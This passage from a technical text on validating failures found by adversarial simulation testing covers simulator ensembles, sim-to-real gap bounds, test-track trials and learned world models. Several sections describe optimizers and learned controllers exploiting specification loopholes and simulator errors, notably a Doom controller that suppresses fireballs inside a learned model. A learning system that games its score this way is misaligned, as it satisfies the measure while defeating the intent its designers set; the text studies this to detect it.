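The procedure first searches each simulator separately for roads on which the car leaves its lane. It sorts the roads from each search into a grid by number of turns and sharpest curvature. It then runs every road from each search in the other simulator, so that both grids contain the same roads. Finally, it calculates each cell's failure rate in each simulator and multiplies the two rates.

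In one cell, for roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero. In another, for roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, it failed every time in both, so the product was 1. The team compared these predictions with a third simulator, which models a real electric car at 1:16 scale. In that simulator, the car never failed in the three-turn cell and failed half the time in the one-turn cell.

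Multiplying the failure rates doesn't show whether the same roads fail in both simulators. If half the roads in a cell fail in each simulator, the product is 0.25 whether the same roads fail in both or different ones do. Since both simulators have run every road, engineers could instead check which roads fail in both and count them. They need the same check to tell whether an individual finding repeats.

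The merged failure rates correlated better with the third simulator than either sibling's rates did in four of six cases (three networks, each with two kinds of camera image). In one case they correlated worse than both siblings' rates, at 0.450 against 0.469 and 0.521. Merging mainly protects engineers against picking the worse simulator, which they usually can't identify in advance.

### MultiSim

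With digital siblings, each search can use its whole budget on roads that fail in only one simulator. MultiSim, from Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco's *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), avoids this by comparing the simulators during the search.

MultiSim describes a road by five angles and five segment lengths, and starts with 20 random roads. It runs each road in two simulators and gives it four scores: the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, the difference between those two distances, and how much the road differs from earlier ones, which keeps the search varied. A genetic algorithm then combines and alters the better roads, replaces some of the weaker ones with random roads, and repeats the process until time runs out. MultiSim reports a road only if the car strays more than 2.2 m from the centre in both simulators.

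To check the results, the team ran three failing roads from each grid cell five times each in a third simulator that the search had not used. They called a failure valid if it occurred all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single-simulator searches.

The single-simulator searches faced a harder test, because their failures had to repeat in two more simulators, while MultiSim's had to repeat in only one. Much of the gap between 47% and 70% therefore probably comes from having a second verdict, which engineers can also get by rerunning their final findings in another simulator. Scoring during the search adds about five percentage points over digital siblings, and in some setups it also finds several times as many valid failures.

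The averages cover large differences between driving networks. With BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of the small electric car, 99% of failures were valid for one network, 98% for another and about 25% for a third. The best pair for the third network was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid. The team suggests that the best pair depends on whether a system fails mostly in its control or its perception.

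The 99% also depends on the use of Udacity as the checking simulator. The team observed that Udacity's car steers less well than the cars in the other two simulators. A car that steers badly will leave its lane on most difficult roads, so Udacity will reproduce most failures whatever their cause. Its failure rate on difficult roads where the other two cars pass would show how much evidence its confirmation provides.

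An adversarial search could use MultiSim's method with robustness values, but it should cap those values. Suppose the thrown can scores +18.9 in one engine and −0.9 in the other, while holding the can in the air scores +0.20 in both. MultiSim ranks candidates by dominance, so one candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Holding the can doesn't beat the throw, because the throw scores higher in the first engine. The throw would therefore stay in the population and use computing time until the final filter removed it. With robustness capped at +0.05, holding the can is at least as good in both engines and the engines agree on it, so it beats the throw unless the throw is more novel.

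The team also trained a classifier to skip roads on which the simulators would probably disagree. This raised the number of valid failures per run for the third network from 4.1 to 8.3. The predicted disagreements lay between the areas of the grid where the car failed and those where it passed, so probably many of them are close calls, in which a small difference of any kind changes the verdict, and only some are artifacts.

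### SimFusion

Running every candidate in two detailed simulators takes a lot of compute. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast simulator where it is likely to give the same verdict as a detailed one, and the detailed one everywhere else.

Before the search, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether they agree on pass or fail. It then trains a classifier to predict the probability of agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. During the search, SimFusion runs each candidate in the fast simulator if this probability is above 0.8 and in the detailed one otherwise. The resulting score guides the genetic algorithm as usual. At the end, the team reran the fast simulator's failures in the detailed one and counted only those that repeated.

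The study tested two driving systems, each in a detailed simulator and a fast one. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA, with simulated laser sensing. The fast one gave the system exact positions and used a simplified model of the car's motion. For FrenetiX, a motion planner, the detailed simulator was BeamNG and the fast one was CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional. Over 592 paired scenarios, the fast and detailed simulators agreed 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% of the time for FrenetiX.

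In nearly all the scenarios where the simulators agreed, both reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, or about ten. Given the rates of disagreement, that is only about 4% to 7% of the scenarios in which at least one simulator reported a failure. A high overall agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a finding will repeat.

SimFusion still benefited from the fast simulator. In the same search time, it found an average of 156 confirmed failures per search, 2.1 times the 74 found with the detailed simulator alone, and it needed 31% fewer detailed runs. Most of the gain seems to come from mixing in fast runs, since choosing between the simulators at random did nearly as well. The team credits the learned choice of simulator, but SimFusion found only 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that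 implies about 36 failures per search with random choice, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 for detailed simulation alone.

The saving means that some failures are missed. The team used the detailed simulator to run a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast one and gone no further. In the emergency braking test for Autoware Mini, 20% of the sample failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did.

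SimFusion uses the detailed simulator as ground truth, so failures caused by that simulator's own artifacts count as confirmed. A failure like the one in which a car drove through a street barrier in CARLA would count. The team also ran CARLA with a time step of 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 m. Repeating some of the confirmed failures with a shorter step would show whether they depend on the step length.

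### What two simulators may share

MultiSim's definition of a valid failure assumes that a failure in all three simulators reveals a true defect in the driving system. But two of the three, Udacity and Donkey, are rigid-body simulators built on the Unity game engine, and the team tested none of the failures on a real car. The comparison for digital siblings has a similar weakness, since its reference is also the Donkey simulator.

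The shared game engine may not matter much for lane keeping. In five of the six digital-sibling cases, BeamNG's failure rates correlated better with Donkey's than Udacity's did. At the 30 km/h used in these tests, the models of the car and the camera images probably matter more than the contact calculations. For a robot gripper, contact is the main source of artifacts, so a shared engine is a serious problem. Product names don't always reveal one:

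| Physics engine | Simulators and benchmarks that use it |
|---|---|
| PhysX | Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab, ManiSkill, RoboTwin, Udacity |
| MuJoCo | MJX, MJWarp, LIBERO, RoboCasa |

A throw in RoboTwin that repeats in ManiSkill may therefore come from the same few lines of PhysX.

Separately written engines can also simplify contact in the same way. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three laws for rigid bodies. Under the Signorini condition, a contact can push but not pull, and its force is zero when the bodies separate. Coulomb's law limits friction to the pushing force times the friction coefficient. The maximum dissipation principle makes sliding friction act directly against the motion. Solving all three together is difficult, so engines relax some of them.

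According to *ComFree-Sim*, both MuJoCo and Drake treat contact as a "cone complementarity problem". *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that this formulation keeps the two friction laws but relaxes the Signorini condition, so sliding bodies push on each other across a small gap of

gap = time step · μ · sliding speed

With a time step of 2 ms and μ = 0.5, a gripper pad that slides past a can at 1 m/s pushes on it from 1 mm away. At 5 m/s the gap is 5 mm. If a finding depends on this force, MuJoCo and Drake may both reproduce it. Halving the time step also halves the gap, so the earlier check in a single simulator could reveal the error even if the second simulator reproduces it.

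The false overlap that threw the can arose in collision detection, before PhysX computed any contact forces. Le Lidec and colleagues ran all their contact solvers with the same collision library so that any differences would come from the solvers. That is sensible for comparing solvers, but if the same setup were used to check a finding, every solver would receive the same false overlap. Importing the same 3D model, already split into the same small pieces, can also carry a geometric problem from one simulator to another.

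Perfect sensors are another shared simplification. Suppose the arm holds the can at 1.10 m with its fingers covering the marker that the camera reads. If both simulators pass the can's true height to the formula, it gives +0.20 in both. The real camera could not detect the covered marker, so the formula would receive no height and could not count the run as a success.

### Real behavior that fails to repeat

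A genuine finding also may not reappear because the second simulator is too crude to reproduce it. SimFusion's fast simulator for Autoware Mini has no laser sensor, so it can't reproduce a failure that begins with a bad laser reading. Most of the differences between its results and CARLA's were failures that it missed.

Differences in how two simulators set up a task can have the same effect. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained controllers in one engine and ran them in another engine's version of the same task, with 100 random seeds for each combination. With one learning algorithm, controllers trained to balance a pendulum in MuJoCo averaged 199 out of 200 there and 112 in PyBullet. Those trained in PyBullet averaged 182 there but only 2.4 in MuJoCo.

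Contact forces are an unlikely cause, because balancing a pendulum involves hardly any contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) assumes that rigid bodies move identically in its three simulators until they touch. The two versions of the task more likely differed in details such as masses, motor strength or units. In a walking task from the same experiments, the PyBullet version filled most of its variables with dummy values.

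A finding stored as a fixed list of motor commands may fail after the first small difference in contact, because the commands can't adjust to what happens as a trained controller can. Giving the second simulator the gripper's path and letting a feedback controller follow it is better. If the finding still doesn't repeat, engineers can run a short search around it, for example 200 runs with the grip shifted by a few millimetres or degrees. A can that falls off the shelf edge at the original angle but stays there at an angle two degrees steeper is still evidence of a gap in the specification. The search has to stay short and close to the original, or it may find an artifact of the second simulator instead.

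### Choosing the second simulator

The second simulator should make different errors from the first and still be able to show the behavior, but it doesn't have to be more accurate. The suspected cause is a good guide to which simulator to choose. If an object suddenly flies off, the engineers need different collision code, and they should rebuild the container from simple shapes instead of importing the same mesh. If the finding depends on fast rubbing in MuJoCo, Drake is a poor choice because it shares the relaxed contact law. Bullet or ODE, built mainly for games and animation, would be more likely to make different errors.

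The choice of a second simulator is often limited. Fewer than half of the engines surveyed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* come with a multi-fingered robot hand, so engineers may have to build the robot model themselves, which can introduce errors. The survey also warns against ranking engines by their published figures for how far bodies sink into each other, because those figures come from tests with different loads and motions.

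Before using the second simulator on new findings, engineers should test it on known cases. These could include 20 ordinary lifts, 20 variations of an artifact that they have already traced to its cause, and some unusual motions that they have seen on the real arm. The results show how often real behavior repeats and how often artifacts do. Suppose that half of all findings are artifacts, and that real findings repeat 80% of the time and artifacts 10%. A finding that repeats is then real with probability

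0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

and one that doesn't repeat is still real with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%. If the simulators share a defect and artifacts repeat 70% of the time, a successful repeat raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. These rates are invented. The measured ones come from driving systems, which correct their own course and rarely touch anything, so they are a poor substitute for testing the team's own simulators.

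### Repeating the verdict and the breach of intent

In falsification, a finding repeats if the controller violates the specification again in the second simulator. A loophole repeats only if the run there satisfies the formula and still defeats the specification's purpose.

The can jammed against the front edge of the shelf scores +0.02 in the first simulator. In the second simulator, the same motion tips the can over the edge and leaves it standing on the shelf, which scores +0.05. Both scores are positive, so a filter like MultiSim's would treat the two simulators as agreeing, even though the second run did the task properly. If the can falls to the floor instead, the task fails again, but this time the formula rejects the run. Neither result confirms the gap, though the short search around the original motion may still confirm it.

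Engineers therefore need a separate check for the breach, written for the particular finding. For the jammed can, the check could require that the can is not standing on the shelf board at the end of the run. Such a check is much easier to write than a complete specification because it only has to recognize one kind of bad behavior.

They should also compare how the behavior arises in each simulator. MultiSim measures only the car's largest distance from the lane centre, so it counts leaving the lane on the left in one simulator and on the right in the other as the same failure. For the can, recording the contact forces prevents this mistake. When the arm holds the can at 1.10 m, the gripper should be carrying the can's weight in both simulators.

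## Comparing a finding with the physical system

Two simulators can share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove that the real system can behave the same way. A physical trial gives better evidence. Some findings don't need a new trial, because the engineers already know how far the simulator's signals can stray from the real ones, and the findings' margins are larger than that.

### What a bounded gap proves

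Suppose the simulated and real heights of the can never differ by more than e during a run. The scores of the comparison h ≥ 0.9 then also differ by at most e, and "not" leaves the size of the difference unchanged. For "always", take the moment in the time window when the simulated score is lowest. The real score at that moment is at most e higher, so the real minimum is at most e above the simulated one. Swapping the two runs shows that it is also at most e below. The same argument works for "eventually", "and" and "or", so however many operators the formula has,

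|ρ_real − ρ_sim| ≤ e

A simulated robustness value above e therefore stays positive on the real arm, and one below −e stays negative. With e = 0.3 m, the can runs come out as follows:

| Simulated run | Simulated score | Possible real scores | Real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm holds the can at 1.25 m | +0.35 | +0.05 to +0.65 | satisfied |
| Arm holds the can at 1.10 m | +0.20 | −0.10 to +0.50 | open |
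| Can stands on the shelf | +0.05 | −0.25 to +0.35 | open |
| Can stays on the floor | −0.90 | −1.20 to −0.60 | violated |

The proof assumes that the score of each comparison changes no faster than the signals do. Writing the requirement as 2h ≥ 1.8 doesn't change its meaning, but it doubles every score and every difference, so the margin has to exceed 0.6. A condition on the distance between the can and the gripper also needs a margin of 0.6 m, because each position can be off by 0.3 m. The real height in this argument is the height the camera reports, so e has to cover the camera's error as well as the arm's.

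For a loophole, the separate check for the breach also needs a margin, such as the can's distance in front of the shelf at the end of the run. If the arm holds the can at 1.25 m and half a metre in front of the shelf, the formula scores +0.35 and the breach check scores +0.50. With e = 0.3 m for both quantities, the real can would still be at least 0.2 m from the shelf, and the formula would still accept the run. This establishes that the loophole exists on the physical system without a physical test.

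The can jammed against the shelf edge scores only +0.02, so this argument holds only if the simulator is accurate to within 2 cm. The argument is easier to strengthen for the run that holds the can at 1.10 m, because the engineers can raise the arm by 15 cm in the simulator and get the same loophole with a large enough margin.

### Differences in timing

Delay alone can make the real arm's motion differ from the simulated motion by the full amount allowed. If the can rises at 1 m/s, a lag of 0.3 seconds makes the simulated and real heights differ by 0.3 m during the lift. Shifting the entire run by 0.3 seconds doesn't correct this if the delay varies between movements.

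The Skorokhod metric allows for such delays. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one trace satisfies a formula, any trace less than δ away in this metric satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxed version loosens each condition on a signal by the most that the condition can change when the signals change by δ. It loosens each time limit by 2δ, because the limit applies to the time between two moments, and each moment can shift by up to δ.

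Engineers can use the theorem in reverse by checking a stricter formula in simulation. With δ = 0.3, counted in both metres and seconds, the stricter version of the can specification is

F≤27.4 G≤2.6 (h ≥ 1.2)

If a simulated run satisfies the stricter formula, every real run less than δ away from it satisfies the original, which requires 0.9 m for 2 seconds, starting within 28 seconds. The run at 1.25 m satisfies the stricter formula if the arm holds the can there for 2.6 seconds. Treating a difference of 0.3 seconds as equal to one of 0.3 m is arbitrary, and the engineers can rescale time or length before computing the distance.

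The recorded traces also consist of samples joined by straight lines. Deshmukh and colleagues account for this by adding twice the largest interpolation error to the distance. If the camera samples slowly and the can moves fast, that correction could be larger than the distance.

### Estimating the gap from recorded runs

The value of e has to come from measurements. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) estimate it by random sampling. They send a robot to a random position, give it a random command, and compare its state one time step later with a simple model's prediction. They use the largest error in the sample as the bound.

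With 600 random samples, this bound (the largest sampled error) covers at least 99.5% of further samples with 95% confidence. This is because the chance that all 600 errors stay below the threshold that only 0.5% of errors exceed is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. For small mobile robots at Georgia Tech's Robotarium, 600 samples gave a bound of 0.198, a figure that combines position in metres with heading in radians. This bound was above the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 samples the team collected. For a four-legged robot, the team took 100 samples, which is enough to cover 97% with the same confidence.

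This bound applies to single steps. A 30-second run on the Robotarium has about 900 steps, and if the errors were independent, all 900 would stay within a 99.5% bound only about 1% of the time. Small errors can also add up. To account for this, Akella and colleagues add a random disturbance, no larger than the bound, to every step of the model and choose controllers that still succeed. These controllers succeeded in 40 randomized trials on the Robotarium and 10 on the four-legged robot. The trials are good evidence for controllers meant to behave well, though random disturbances rarely push in the worst direction for long.

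When the verdict is on a whole run, applying the same counting to whole runs is simpler. If engineers record 59 random runs and take the largest difference between simulation and reality, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of further runs of the same kind will differ by no more than that amount.

The team's other study from that year, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measures the gap as a difference in robustness value. The specification required that, after a new command, a walking robot's forward speed not overshoot by too much in the first half second and then stay close to the commanded value for one second. An optimizer searched for the command with the lowest robustness value in simulation, and separately for the command with the largest difference between the simulated and real values. On average over repeated runs, the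 real robustness value can't be lower than the lowest simulated value minus the largest difference.

In the laboratory, the lowest simulated score was +0.014 and the largest gap was 0.105, which gives a lower bound of −0.091 on the robot's score. The robot's worst run scored −0.0454. The controller had met the specification in simulation but failed it on the robot, probably because the battery was running down and the motors were losing power. The simulated margin was far too small to rely on with a gap that large. A negative lower bound means that failure can't be ruled out from the simulation, not that the robot will fail. The gap also depended on the ground, and rose to 0.127 on a ramp.

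If the engineers measure the gap in the score, they don't have to bound every signal, but the result applies to only one formula. To confirm a loophole, they would also have to measure the gap in the breach score.

### Gap functions

A single bound on the simulator's error must cover the worst case anywhere, so it can be far too large for ordinary motion. Two recent studies instead use a function that bounds the error separately for each state and command. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, measure the difference between two systems on a dense grid of states and commands and train a neural network to output an upper bound on it. To extend the bound between grid points, they assume the difference changes at a limited rate and add the most it could change over the distance to the nearest point.

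*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the idea to simulators that behave partly at random. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. One designed with the new function hit none, although the formal guarantee covers only the average path.

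Both studies compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator instead of a physical robot, so neither measures the gap to a real system. They leave real data to future work. The bounds can also be loose. In the 2026 study, the bound on a wheeled robot's position is about 11 cm for each 0.01-second step, although the robot can drive at most 1 cm in that time.

The method is hard to use for a gripper, partly because the grid grows quickly. Seven joints have 14 positions and velocities in total, so ten values for each would make 10¹⁴ states, before counting commands. Contact also breaks the assumption of gradual change. A finger 1 mm away from the can exerts no force on it but may push hard after moving 1 mm further, so the simulator's error can jump between neighboring grid points. The false overlap that threw the can appeared only in some positions, and a grid of samples could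 easily have missed it.

### Where the recorded runs stop

All these bounds apply only to the kind of run that produced them, so a bound from gentle lifts doesn't cover rough handling. If 59 gentle lifts give an e of 0.02 m, the thrown can's score of +18.9 is more than 900 times that bound, but the proof still can't be used to confirm the throw as real.

Sampling the rough motions as well would help only partly. A bound that covers 99.5% of random samples does not limit the size of the errors in the other 0.5%. If a search tries a million candidates from the same distribution, about 5,000 may exceed the bound, and an optimizer is likely to return one of these.

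A better defence is to search for the inputs where the simulator and the robot differ most, as the optimizer did for the walking robot. Deshmukh and colleagues built a similar tool that searches for the input that makes two simulated models diverge most. With a physical robot, each comparison requires a real run, and the walking study varied only one number, the commanded speed. A search over the 70 joint positions of the arm would need far more runs than most teams could carry out. For an unusual finding, it is usually easier to test that finding on the physical robot.

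### A pedestrian on a test track

The best-documented trials of this kind come from falsification. Fremont and colleagues used the LGSVL simulator to build a detailed copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They then tested a self-driving Lincoln MKZ at the site, running the open-source driving software Apollo 3.5.

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. The scenario varies in when the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds after the car begins to move), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The specification requires the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay above 2.5 m, so the robustness value is the smallest distance minus 2.5 m.

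The team simulated 1,294 random combinations, of which about 2% violated the specification. They plotted the scores against the three numbers and picked seven test cases by eye: two failures (F1 and F2), three safe cases that lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2). Then they ran each case several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Test case | Score in simulation | Scores on the track | Unsafe runs |
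|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, +1.52, +3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, +0.74, −0.92, −0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | +1.55 | +4.70, +5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | +2.28 | +0.90 to +11.88 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | +3.35 | −0.56, +3.86, +3.23 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | +2.95 | +0.29, +6.00, +5.35 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | +3.45 | +3.86, +6.50 | 0 of 2 |

The 62.5% of unsafe cases that repeated on the track are thus 5 runs out of 8, and the 93.3% of safe cases are 14 out of 15. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 31% to 86% for the unsafe cases and 70% to 99% for the safe ones. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation come from only two test cases, F1 and F2. The simulated verdicts were still informative. If they had been unrelated to the track results, F1 and F2 would have produced at least five of the six unsafe track runs less than 1% of the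 time, assuming independent runs.

Simulated scores were poor predictors of track scores. M2 scored +2.28 in simulation and +11.88 in one track run, a difference of 9.6 m, which is far larger than any simulated score in the table. The argument from a bounded gap therefore could not have settled any of these verdicts. The team also repeated four track runs in the simulator, using the timings recorded on the track, and computed the Skorokhod distance between each run and its repeat. The distances ranged from about 5 to 11, in metres or seconds. Relaxing the condition "more than 2.5 m apart" by even 5 m makes it always true.

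M3 had a higher simulated score (+3.35) than S1, but one of its track runs was a very near miss. The team had classed M3 as marginal because it had failing neighbors. In this small sample, failing neighbors were a better warning of trouble on the track than the simulated score.

The simulator and track tests differed in many ways. The track equipment couldn't trigger the dummy automatically, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered it by hand. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model the slight uphill slope. Apollo also ran on different computers in the two settings. Even within the simulator, five identical runs of one case gave noticeably different paths. Repeating each track run in the simulator with the timings recorded on the track was a good precaution, because it separates errors in setting up the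 trial from errors in the simulator.

The team diagnosed the unsafe runs from the track recordings. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. It mispredicted the pedestrian's path in another run and alternated between yielding and driving on in the remaining four. The track figures measure only whether the verdicts matched, because a simulated failure could count as repeated even if the failure on the track had a different cause. The collision scored −0.44, but a run without a collision scored worse, at −0.92, because the formula measures from the car's centre and the car is much longer than it is wide.

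### A weeding robot in real and virtual fields

Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and checked whether each verdict held. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) compared the complete lists of problems found in field tests and in simulation. Oz is a 120 kg robot that drives between rows of vegetables and weeds them. It follows the plants with a laser scanner, and at the end of each row it uses cameras to find red stakes that guide its U-turn. The manufacturer, Naïo Technologies, had tested it in five field sessions. The researchers ran the same control software in randomly generated virtual fields, in a simulator with fairly crude physics, and then reviewed the failures with Naïo's engineers.

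| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns between rows | found | found |
| Too little space allowed for U-turns | not noticed | found |
| Wrong course after losing sight of the plants | found | found |
| Slow alignment at the start of a row | found | found with a new check |
| Seeing one red stake as two | found | missed |
| Skidding that misled the robot about its position | found | missed |
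| Late stop after an error | not seen | false alarm |
| Excessive speed on downward slopes | not seen | false alarm |

A ninth problem, in which the robot sometimes failed to detect the end of a row, had no diagnosis, so nobody could say whether the simulated and real cases had the same cause.

The simulation did well on the most important problem, faulty U-turns, which accounted for 15 of the 23 failures that the field operators noted. Naïo eventually rewrote the U-turn software from scratch. The simulator also revealed a real problem that the field tests had missed, because its automatic check measured how far each turn went beyond the permitted area and the field operators did not.

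Both missed problems depended on details that the simulator left out. Its images were too clean to cause double detections in the camera software, and its model of wheel contact with the ground didn't reproduce skidding accurately. The slow alignment did occur in simulation. The robot wandered at the start of rows in the virtual fields too, but the researchers had switched off the check on its distance from the plants. When they wrote a better check and applied it to the recorded runs, the problem showed up in the results. An engineer who sees a failure on the real robot but not in the simulator's results should therefore look through the recorded runs before blaming the simulator's physics.

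The false alarms about excessive speed came from the crude physics, while those about late stops came from a mistake in the scripts that ran the simulation. The late stops were interspersed with many correct ones. Changing the time step or the physics engine might not have exposed the scripting mistake if the scripts had stayed the same. The researchers disabled the check for excessive speed to stop those false alarms, so the simulation could no longer detect real cases either.

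By this count, two of the six diagnosed problems found in simulation were false, though these tests were random rather than adversarial.

### Choosing findings for physical trials

Physical trials are slow. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. A team with only one such day has to choose its runs carefully.

A single trial in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that the finding was an artifact. If a real problem shows up in 62.5% of runs, as the unsafe cases did on the track, one run misses it 37.5% of the time, and three runs all miss it about 5% of the time. Repeating trials greatly reduces the number of findings that can be tested, since 25 runs are enough for only eight findings at three runs each.

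Engineers can run fewer physical trials if they first group the findings by mechanism. One trial is enough for thirty simulated runs in which the arm holds the can in the air at slightly different heights, preferably a trial of a version that recurs reliably in simulation. Fremont and colleagues suggest that test cases that vary less in simulation are more likely to be reproducible on the track. Trials are most useful for findings that could still be either simulator or specification defects. Findings already traced to a simulator defect can therefore wait, and so can those whose margins exceed the gap measured between the simulator and the physical system on similar motions.

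Some of the physical runs should be controls. The car's 15 runs of safe cases made it possible to judge whether 5 unsafe runs out of 8 was more than its ordinary failure rate. For the arm, two of the eight runs might be a normal lift and a run that comes close to a loophole without satisfying the formula. Controls also reveal problems with the setup, such as a badly calibrated camera.

The size of a finding's score is a poor reason to choose it for testing on the physical system. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests built to provoke failures are good at exposing faults but don't estimate risk, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. It cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.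 It also notes that no rigorous method yet translates a simulator's fidelity into a measurable risk. For a fixed controller, it makes sense to test the findings that are likely in normal use and would do the most harm. If the formula will be used as a training goal, a finding's rarity is less reassuring, because a learning agent can learn to reach a loophole that a well-behaved controller would almost never reach.

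Some findings will be impractical to test with the equipment at hand. The simulated pedestrian failures included a second group with long starting delays, which the team left out because the track equipment made those cases harder to run. Such findings should stay on the list as untested.

### Trying dangerous findings at reduced speed or force

When the optimizer searched for the walking robot's largest gap between simulation and reality on the ramp, it chose the direction and speed most likely to make the robot slip or topple, which led to catastrophic failures. Engineers can start physical testing with a weaker version of a finding, but they need to run that version in the simulator first. If the behavior disappears in simulation at half speed, its absence from a half-speed physical trial is not evidence of a simulator defect.

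Slowing the arm down can hide a finding that depends on acceleration. When an arm follows the same path at half speed, its accelerations fall to a quarter, while the can's weight stays the same. Suppose the arm accelerates the can upward at 8 m/s² at full speed. The gripper must then support 17.8 N per kilogram, but only 11.8 N per kilogram at half speed. If the can slips at 15 N per kilogram, the slow trial will miss the slip. Holding a can in the air or jamming it against the shelf edge hardly depends on speed, so a slow trial is a fair test of those findings. The time limits in the formula must also double, or a slow run may fail only because it ran out of time.

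For the can that the gripper pinches against the floor, reducing the force is better. The earlier energy budget gave a maximum launch speed of about 7 m/s with a 50 N grip. If the give is proportional to the force, a tenth of the force supplies a hundredth of the energy, so at 5 N the can leaves at no more than about 0.7 m/s and rises no more than about 2.5 cm. A launch speed caused by a false overlap in the simulator need not depend on grip force in this way. If the simulated can still launches at 22 m/s with a 5 N grip, the engineers can safely refute that prediction on the physical system. If it launches only above 40 N, they have to raise the force gradually, and a behavior with a threshold, such as the can buckling, may appear without warning.

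Another option is to replace the object that could be harmed. The pedestrian dummy was soft, and its makers had designed it to look like a real pedestrian to the car's sensors, so the car could drive at its normal speed. A substitute has to keep the property that the finding depends on. A foam-covered can would protect the gripper, but it would change friction and stiffness, which probably determine whether a pinched can squirts out.

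Engineers who raise the speed or force in stages should compare the heights and forces measured at each stage with a simulation of that stage. This gives them a value of e for the kind of motion in question, which they could not get from the recordings of gentle lifts. If the gap between measurement and simulation grows faster than the finding's margin as the force rises, they should stop, because they can no longer use the simulator to judge whether the next stage is safe.

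## When the simulator is a learned model

Some simulators are neural networks rather than equations of motion. Engineers train the network on recordings to predict a robot's next state, or its next camera image, from the recent ones and the robot's commands. To simulate a run, they feed each prediction back in as input for the next. This saves them from modelling every object by hand, including cloth and liquids, which are hard for physics engines to simulate.

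An engineer has fewer ways to check a finding when the simulator is a learned model. A network usually has a fixed time step and no solver to replace, so the engineer usually can't rerun the test with a smaller step or a different solver. The false overlap that threw the can came from one threshold in PhysX, and lowering it fixed the problem. A learned simulator has no such threshold to correct, because its weights together produce every prediction. It also has no built-in laws of motion. Engineers can still test its predictions against those laws, but a prediction can satisfy them and still be wrong.

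A physics engine applies the same equations to rough handling as to gentle lifts, but a neural network's errors tend to grow as situations differ more from its training data. They can also grow during a run, because each prediction is based on the previous one, including its errors.

### A game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described an early case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They used a task from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a network on recordings of random play to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then evolved a small controller using only these predictions.

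In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the controller made it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller visits states far from the training data, where the network is wrong. Their controller could also read the network's internal state, like a player who can read the game engine's memory. An adversarial search is therefore safer if it sees only what the robot's sensors would report.

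Their remedy was to make the predictions noisier. The network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the samples spread:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

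Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reports that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the player does. A higher temperature adds noise, which made exploits harder to find, but too much noise made the game too hard to learn. Scores in the learned game fall as the temperature rises, so only tests in the real game could show that 1.15 was the best setting.

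### How far a small error can mislead a search

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that if a search can adjust its policy continuously, every model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the real ranking is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies score the same.

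The paper also limits how large these reversals can be. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities over all states and actions, and H the number of steps that the score effectively looks ahead. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the model and reality can't both prefer opposite policies by more than

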